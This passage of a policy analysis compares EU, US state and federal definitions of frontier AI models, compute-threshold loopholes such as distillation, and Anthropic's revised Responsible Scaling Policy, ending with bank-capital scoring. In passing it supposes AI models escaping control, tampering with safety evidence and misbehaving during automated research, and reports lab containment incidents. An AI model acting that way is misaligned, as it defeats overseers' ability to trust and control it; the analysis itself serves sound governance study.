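- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think it is higher.

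The company also has to allow a margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If a model qualifies as similarly safe for a particular risk, the company doesn't have to get outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release or give them free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The Code doesn't require companies to publish a summary of the safety report for similarly safe models either. The company still has to assess the risks itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

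In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for each one.

This rule avoids two of the main problems with rank. It covers tendencies and safeguards as well as ability, so a model with the same test scores as its reference but weaker safeguards could fail. A company can usually compare a new model with one of its own, so it doesn't need its rivals' secret results. The reference model also doesn't change when the leaders improve.

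SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how strict the comparison could be. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two biology tests but about three points better on virology. To use GPT-6 Astra as a reference for biological risk, OpenAI would have to show that the virology gain was negligible or didn't materially increase the risk, and an average of the three scores wouldn't be enough to show that.

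The rule has weaknesses. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. If a company used each new model as the reference for the next, small gains could add up, as they could under Amodei's waiting period. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped, which is a long time if the danger is serious.

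### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

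The Commission unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A team this small has a good reason to start with the leading models, whatever the law's exact definition.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews reports in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the first test of enforcement concerns the containment incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company could easily deny that its best models are among the most advanced, so the case is unlikely to settle how advanced a model must be to fall within the class. No publicly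 known decision has yet depended on the relative definition.

Older models may make it necessary to answer the question. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. Some of those models were trained with more than 10^25 operations and were among the best in the world when they came out. By the deadline they will be at least two years old, and any developer still selling one will have a reason to argue that it no longer belongs in the class.

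## Fixed compute thresholds in American law

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler rule than the EU's relative definition. In California and New York, a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, regardless of how it compares with other models. The main federal bill uses the same threshold. The state laws and the federal bill all put the heaviest duties on large developers.

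| | Training compute | Size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | The same as California's |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
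| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

California's definitions appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the formal name of SB 53. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the New York law originally covered only models whose compute had also cost more than $100 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law.

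A bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two committees the same day. Under the bill, every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

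A company would need to meet only one part of the size test in Anthropic's June proposal, but both parts of the test in the FRONTIER Act. This difference matters for new companies. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing. Anthropic's proposal would cover it fully. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the lightest duties, because it has no revenue, and it would not be a large developer in California or New York either.

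### Who can move the lines

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour a compute threshold over a capability threshold, because nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists.

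The law also tells the department that the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative aim. If the department follows it, the threshold will rise as the largest training runs grow, and California's fixed rule will gradually become a rank-relative one with a delay of a year or more.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review the thresholds at least every two years, but allows the official only to increase them. The official must choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but lowering it would take a new act of Congress.

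The limit would matter most in an emergency. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but not a model below 10^26, because it wouldn't count as a frontier model. States would have trouble regulating models below the threshold themselves. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations covering transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, aimed at laws such as SB 53 and RAISE.

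One argument for a threshold that an official can't lower is that it assures small developers that nobody will extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Another federal bill goes further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 threshold, but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into effect.

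Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It also concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. LawAI describes a common way to combine stability with flexibility, in which the legislature writes a general definition into the statute and an agency keeps a more specific one up to date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier bill, recommends being ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value.

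### More models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as companies use more compute for training. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would cover through 2028.

1. They estimated that the world's total computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the past growth of training compute (6.3-fold).
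2. They assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year would take somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.
4. They divided the rest among smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a tenfold range of the largest typically took about 90 per cent.
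5. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and counted the models above each line.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
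| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The comparison exaggerates how much more manageable the relative line is, because the first two columns of figures are running totals and the last counts only one year's releases. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, against 15 within the relative band. The relative line would still halve the regulator's work on new models and keep that work about the same from year to year.

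A less obvious drawback for the regulator is that the lower edge of the tenfold band rises with the frontier. In the median forecast, the largest training run of 2028 uses a little over 10^28 operations, so the band would begin a little above 10^27. It would exclude a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, though that much compute would have made it one of the largest models in the world in 2025. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

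Later counts fit the forecast, but they run only to about the middle of 2025. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that its researchers estimate used at least 10^25 operations, and two of those (Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4) have estimates above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's ranges for the end of 2025 began at 32 models for the lower threshold and 3 for the higher one, so the first count had already reached its range and the second was one model short. Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models for the lower threshold, because many developers don't publish their compute.

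A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gave similar results. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so both are likely to undercount once a threshold is far below the compute used for the leading models. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within their ranges, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had fitted the method partly to those years.

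Covering more models isn't necessarily a fault. If danger begins at 10^26, a regulator with 81 dangerous models to watch has more work because there is more danger. The size test also limits the number of companies with heavy duties, since one large company may own a dozen of the models. Covering more models is most wasteful if the threshold was too low to begin with, or if better defences have since made the older models harmless.

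### Dangerous abilities below the line

As training gets more efficient, developers can train models with dangerous abilities while staying below a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

The compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling faster than threefold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the fall at about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. Its author, Anson Ho, treated the figure as a guess and gave an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

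| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If a model trained with just over 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, the best guess is that a company could train an equally dangerous model a year later with a tenth of the compute. Neither state law nor the FRONTIER Act would cover that later model. Anthropic's lower threshold would keep equally dangerous models covered for about one more year.

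Other estimates vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, suggests a 60-fold yearly reduction. Progress is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish their training compute, and because the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work makes progress look faster than it is.

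These figures are about training and are easily confused with the falling price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper estimates that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

The fall may also slow as the amounts get smaller. Ho points to evidence that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the scale of modern models, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute will gain less from the same discoveries. This is a reason to doubt the table's bottom row, though the experiment used far less compute than any model the laws are about.

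Even a leading model can fall below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both are right, GPT-5 wasn't a frontier model by California's definition. But Epoch AI based its estimate on benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could have been on either side of the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model, so it wasn't necessarily avoiding regulation.

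### Getting under the line on purpose

A developer who wanted to avoid the rules could use less training compute in several ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much each might reduce it. The last column applies these estimates to an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations to train.

| Method | Saving in training compute | Compute still needed |
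|---|---|---|
| Reusing another model, for example by distillation | Up to about tenfold | 10^25 |
| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | 20 to 76 per cent | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer | About a hundredfold | 10^24 |

The estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings, and a developer who combined the methods couldn't count on multiplying them.

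Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is probably the most important gap in the American laws. California adds the compute used to train a model originally to the compute used for the developer's later changes to it, which covers fine-tuning and probably expansion. But a distilled model is a new model with a small training run of its own. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but the state dropped this provision when it adopted California's definition.

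Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer has reused another model. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then count as 2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. The regulator would have to know that distillation had taken place, which is hard to establish if the developer denies it. It is also unclear how much of a model's performance distillation explains. When the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did unexpectedly well this summer, Lawfare cited two experts, one of them at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation was the main reason.

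The last method avoids the laws altogether by using more compute when the model runs. A developer can have a smaller model think for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing compute thresholds trigger duties only for training.

Using 1,000 times as much compute on every answer would be expensive for a company serving millions of customers, but an attacker may need only a few good answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each of these would cost $10. A law could hardly count this extra compute in advance, because it depends on what each user does with the model. Testers can account for it better by giving a model plenty of compute when they check for dangerous abilities.

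### Regulating the company

Basing coverage on the developer's size instead of the model's would reduce some of these problems. Distilling a model barely changes a company's annual research spending, which accountants are used to checking. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to research spending spares start-ups unnecessary red tape.

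However, the bill uses a company's size only to set how heavy its duties are, and those duties still concern models above 10^26 operations. If a very large developer distilled a dangerous small model, the bill would require no safety report on it. Anthropic's proposal handles this better because once a company is covered, its regular risk reports have to include every model it offers to outsiders, as well as any much riskier ones it uses internally.

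A company's size is also a rough measure of rank, so a size test has the same weakness as a rule for the leading systems. Both can miss a small company that later builds an equally dangerous model. If that company published the weights, a regulator could learn almost nothing from its size about the harm the model could do.

Fixed amounts of money go out of date too. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier begins at $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that spending went to serving customers, which the bill doesn't count, but spending at this rate could soon bring many companies into a tier meant for a few.

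### Lines that fall

In 2024 California came close to adopting a compute threshold that would fall as training became more efficient. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a draft of SB 1047, the bill Newsom later vetoed, that would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations *in 2024*. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the threshold would have fallen to about 10^24 operations by 2026. The final version of the bill instead used fixed amounts of compute and money, which are much easier for a developer to apply before training starts.

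A falling compute threshold quickly creates a lot of work for regulators. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the threshold falls tenfold, the ratio between them grows fiftyfold a year. A regulator would soon be looking at thousands of models, most of them harmless, and would have to use the threshold only to decide which ones to test.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22, because it is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. People could keep using existing models. The ban would apply even to a developer whose current models were aligned, since Scher and colleagues don't think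 any developer is on track to align a superintelligence.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four other treaty proposals that specify a ban, with compute thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for setting the thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. The parties could change the thresholds later. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, to keep the required compute from falling.

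The ban on research matters because the treaty would leave private clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would need about 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 73 days after one year and in about a week after two. *The Closing Window* (2026) extrapolates this trend and concludes that no compute threshold can work once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

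## Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is ahead

AI companies also write their own safety rules. Anthropic first published its rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards weren't good enough for a model's abilities. Since February 2026, its firmest promises to delay have depended on what its competitors are doing.

### The promise before and after February 2026

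Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) matched safeguards to absolute capability thresholds, such as the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, and no stopgap gave the same assurance, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any equally capable model until its security was good enough. If tests couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

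*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, traces the commitment to pause back to the first version of the policy. But the commitment was never quite unconditional. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. The reason was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

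Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The thresholds are still absolute, and reaching them still triggers some duties whatever competitors do. For example, when AI can largely automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by staff or models. Version 3.0 also moved the promises to delay to Appendix A, which is about competitors.

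Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since then. Anthropic (2026) describes the April change as a clarification that the company may pause whenever it thinks best, even if the policy doesn't require it. The July revision, version 3.4, changed the threshold for automated research. This revision appears to be the latest, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still used its definition on 12 November. The scenarios in Appendix A have stayed the same throughout.

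### What "highly capable" means

Both promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines these as models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

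Anthropic compares the speed with two baselines: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline is new in version 3.4 and can make the threshold much harder to reach.

Suppose the fastest past pace multiplied effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, by 9 a year. Suppose also that without AI's help the pace would since have slowed to a factor of 4. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, would require a factor of 16 (4 × 4), while the July version would require 81 (9 × 9). If AI's help raised the pace to a factor of 20, Anthropic would have met this part of the April test but fallen far short of the July one.

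Anthropic made the change so that the threshold would catch AI progress that feeds on itself. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the old pace instead of accelerating. The distinction is fair, but a company could depend heavily on AI systems to do its research for a time without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic may already be at the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

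On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't seem to meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expects them, so outsiders can't tell whether it will soon have a model that would trigger Appendix A.

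### The three scenarios

| Scenario | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
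| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first scenario, Anthropic would have to show, among other things, that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It would also have to show that nobody could use the model to cause one, including thieves backed by a powerful state and malicious employees with full access, even the chief executive. Since the model might have done much of the safety research, Anthropic would have to consider whether the model had tampered with the evidence.

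In the second scenario, the promise depends on Anthropic's position in safety, regardless of its position in capability. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise. If four competitors are close to a highly capable model and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only about 41 per cent.

The third scenario applies at any level of capability. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Anthropic had nothing as good and could build something similar at a similar cost, it would have to seriously try to do so.

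In the first two scenarios, Anthropic doesn't have to delay if it can't tell how close its competitors are, because it then lacks clear evidence of a lead. It also doesn't have to delay if it can't tell how careful they are. Such doubt will be common because rivals keep their best models secret. A stricter policy could have required Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close.

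### How much delay a lead can buy

A good reason to ask more of the leader is that only the leader's delay postpones the first highly capable model. Suppose Anthropic would build that model in January and the next company would build one in September. If Anthropic waits five months, the first model arrives in June, but if the other company waits five months, the first model still arrives in January.

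The size of Anthropic's lead limits how long it must delay. The policy doesn't specify how large a lead must be to count as "significant". Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, and three months is the smallest lead that counts. If it stops while its competitors continue at the same speed, its promise requires no more delay after five months. It could also work at half speed for ten months, which would use up the same five months of its lead.

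The table compares this with the earlier policy, assuming that the safety work would be the same under both and that Anthropic wouldn't have used the footnote that let it lower its requirements.

| Time needed to make the model safe | Delay under version 2.2 | Version 3.4, eight-month lead | Version 3.4, two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | None |
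| 12 months | 12 months | 5 months | None |

With an eight-month lead, the two policies differ only when the safety work takes more than five months, which is when the model is hardest to make safe. After five months, Anthropic could go ahead without the argument it had been trying to make and still keep its promise.

A lead of eight months may also be optimistic. Epoch AI put the average lead of closed models over open-weight ones at four months, which would allow one month of delay under the same assumptions. Anthropic's nearest competitor probably has a closed model and is probably less than four months behind.

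### A close race with a careless competitor

Appendix A has no scenario for a close race against a competitor that can't show its model is safe. The first promise wouldn't apply because Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead, and the second wouldn't apply because the competitor couldn't show its model was safe. The appendix also has no scenario in which Anthropic is behind such a competitor. In both cases, Anthropic could choose to delay, but the appendix wouldn't require it.

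This could well be the usual situation, since the leading companies' models have been getting closer in performance. Anthropic's reason for rewriting the policy was that a careful developer might stop while others went ahead without strong protections. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the table leaves out. That may be sincere, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

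If Anthropic goes ahead, it may argue that its own systems add little to the risk others already pose (a marginal-risk argument). If it thinks the total risk from AI systems like its own is high and uses this argument to justify continuing, it must say so in its risk report. In the report, Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

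Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. This rule is useful because a company that reported only its marginal risk could make a very dangerous situation sound safe.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which they must refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

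### Three companies with the same excuse

If several companies use marginal-risk reasoning at once, they can together create a risk that none would accept alone. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack, and none has adequate safeguards. An attacker needs only one of the models. Each company refuses to add more than one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe.

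| Number of companies that release | Chance of a catastrophe | Added by the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 1 | 9% | 9 points |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 points |

Each of the three companies expects the other two to release their models. Its own release would then raise the risk of a catastrophe by only half a percentage point, so it goes ahead. With all three models released, the risk is 10 per cent. The companies could remove it by all holding back.

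The arithmetic is right, but each company treats its competitors' releases as unavoidable, even though those competitors are releasing partly because of what they expect that company to do. This reasoning can start before any company releases. Under Anthropic's old footnote, it was enough that a competitor was about to cross the threshold.

Anthropic's second scenario wouldn't get the companies out of this situation. If all three adopted it, they would have to stay careful if they already were, but they wouldn't have to change if they were all careless. A promise to stop *if the others also agree to stop* would help more, because it could move them from the bad outcome to the good one.

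Marginal risk is a much weaker excuse when the danger is misalignment. Suppose each company's model has an independent 4 per cent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 7.8 per cent with two models and 11.5 per cent with three. The third model adds 3.7 points, almost as much as the 4 points it would add if it were the only one. A competitor's dangerous model may already give attackers the ability they want, but it doesn't make anyone else's model less likely to escape. A regulator could reasonably consider marginal-risk arguments about an ability that is already freely available, and be far more sceptical of them when the danger is loss of control.

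### OpenAI's clause and its charter

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception, which applies once another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

In the example, that rule would work better than the reasoning the three companies used. The first release adds nine points, and the company making it can't cite an earlier release as an excuse. If all three companies followed the rule, none could release an unprotected model first. If one company ignored it, the others could still have grounds to relax, but they would have to stay safer than that company. The rule would therefore slow a decline in standards but not fully prevent it.

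OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise that applies when OpenAI is behind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The two companies' promises would complement each other. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. Its one-month lead is too small to require any delay. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped, Anthropic would be eight months ahead of its nearest competitor, and Appendix A could require five months of delay.

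But OpenAI would first have to decide that its main commercial rival deserved help. Terms such as "value-aligned" are vague enough that it could easily decide otherwise, and a company that believes it is the most careful has an obvious reason to keep competing. The charter is also least helpful when several companies are so close that each expects to finish first.

### Whether Anthropic was right to change its promise

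Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

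The three-company example supports part of this defence, because one company's restraint achieved very little in that case. The defence is weaker when the company is the leader, because its delay can postpone the danger for everyone. It is also weaker when the danger is misalignment, because each company's restraint removes most of the risk from its own model.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argues that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thinks readers too easily concluded that the company had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky advocated for the change, regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake, and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

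In a companion essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old footnote supports Karnofsky's point that the promises had exceptions, but the exception was for cases where a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic dropped the general promise in February while saying that the problem it feared hadn't yet arisen. People who had relied on the promise could fairly have expected it to last until that problem arose.

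The change may also matter outside Anthropic. GovAI notes that company frameworks like this one have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. If a law requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself, a weaker framework means a weaker legal duty.

In November 2026 the signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers cited the February change as evidence. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably wouldn't agree on what Anthropic should have promised instead.

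According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October partly by saying that it had held back Mythos for four months. He also wrote in November that if the company ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike the promise in Appendix A, this one doesn't depend on Anthropic's lead, but it would apply only if the company gave up a belief that its whole business depends on.

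Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Eadicicco (2026) reports that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. This pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capability research are evidence that it will accept some delay without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. The pause is also more than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he read Anthropic's filing to go public as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it wouldn't slow down alone.

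Neither step replaces the old promise, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time. A pause in general release also doesn't stop the company from using a new model in its own research, where the danger from automated AI research would begin.

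## Bank regulation: a relative score and a fixed score side by side

American bank regulators have used a relative rule and a fixed rule together for about a decade. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, they made the largest banks hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The amount depends on a score for how much damage the bank's failure would do. The largest American banks must calculate two such scores, one that compares them with the world's other large banks and one that doesn't.

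### How the scores work

The relative score follows the method of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards. The score has five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) set out the American version, which uses twelve measures in these categories.

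1. Supervisors add up each measure across the world's 75 largest banks and any others in the Committee's sample.
2. The bank divides its own figure by that total to get its share.
3. It multiplies each share by the measure's weight and by 10,000, then adds up the results.

A bank with 2 per cent of the world total on every measure scores 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more is classed as "global systemically important" and must hold extra capital worth at least 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily).

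The shares of all the banks add up to the whole, so the average score in a sample of exactly 75 banks is always about 133, however large or small the banks are. This ignores a cap on one category.

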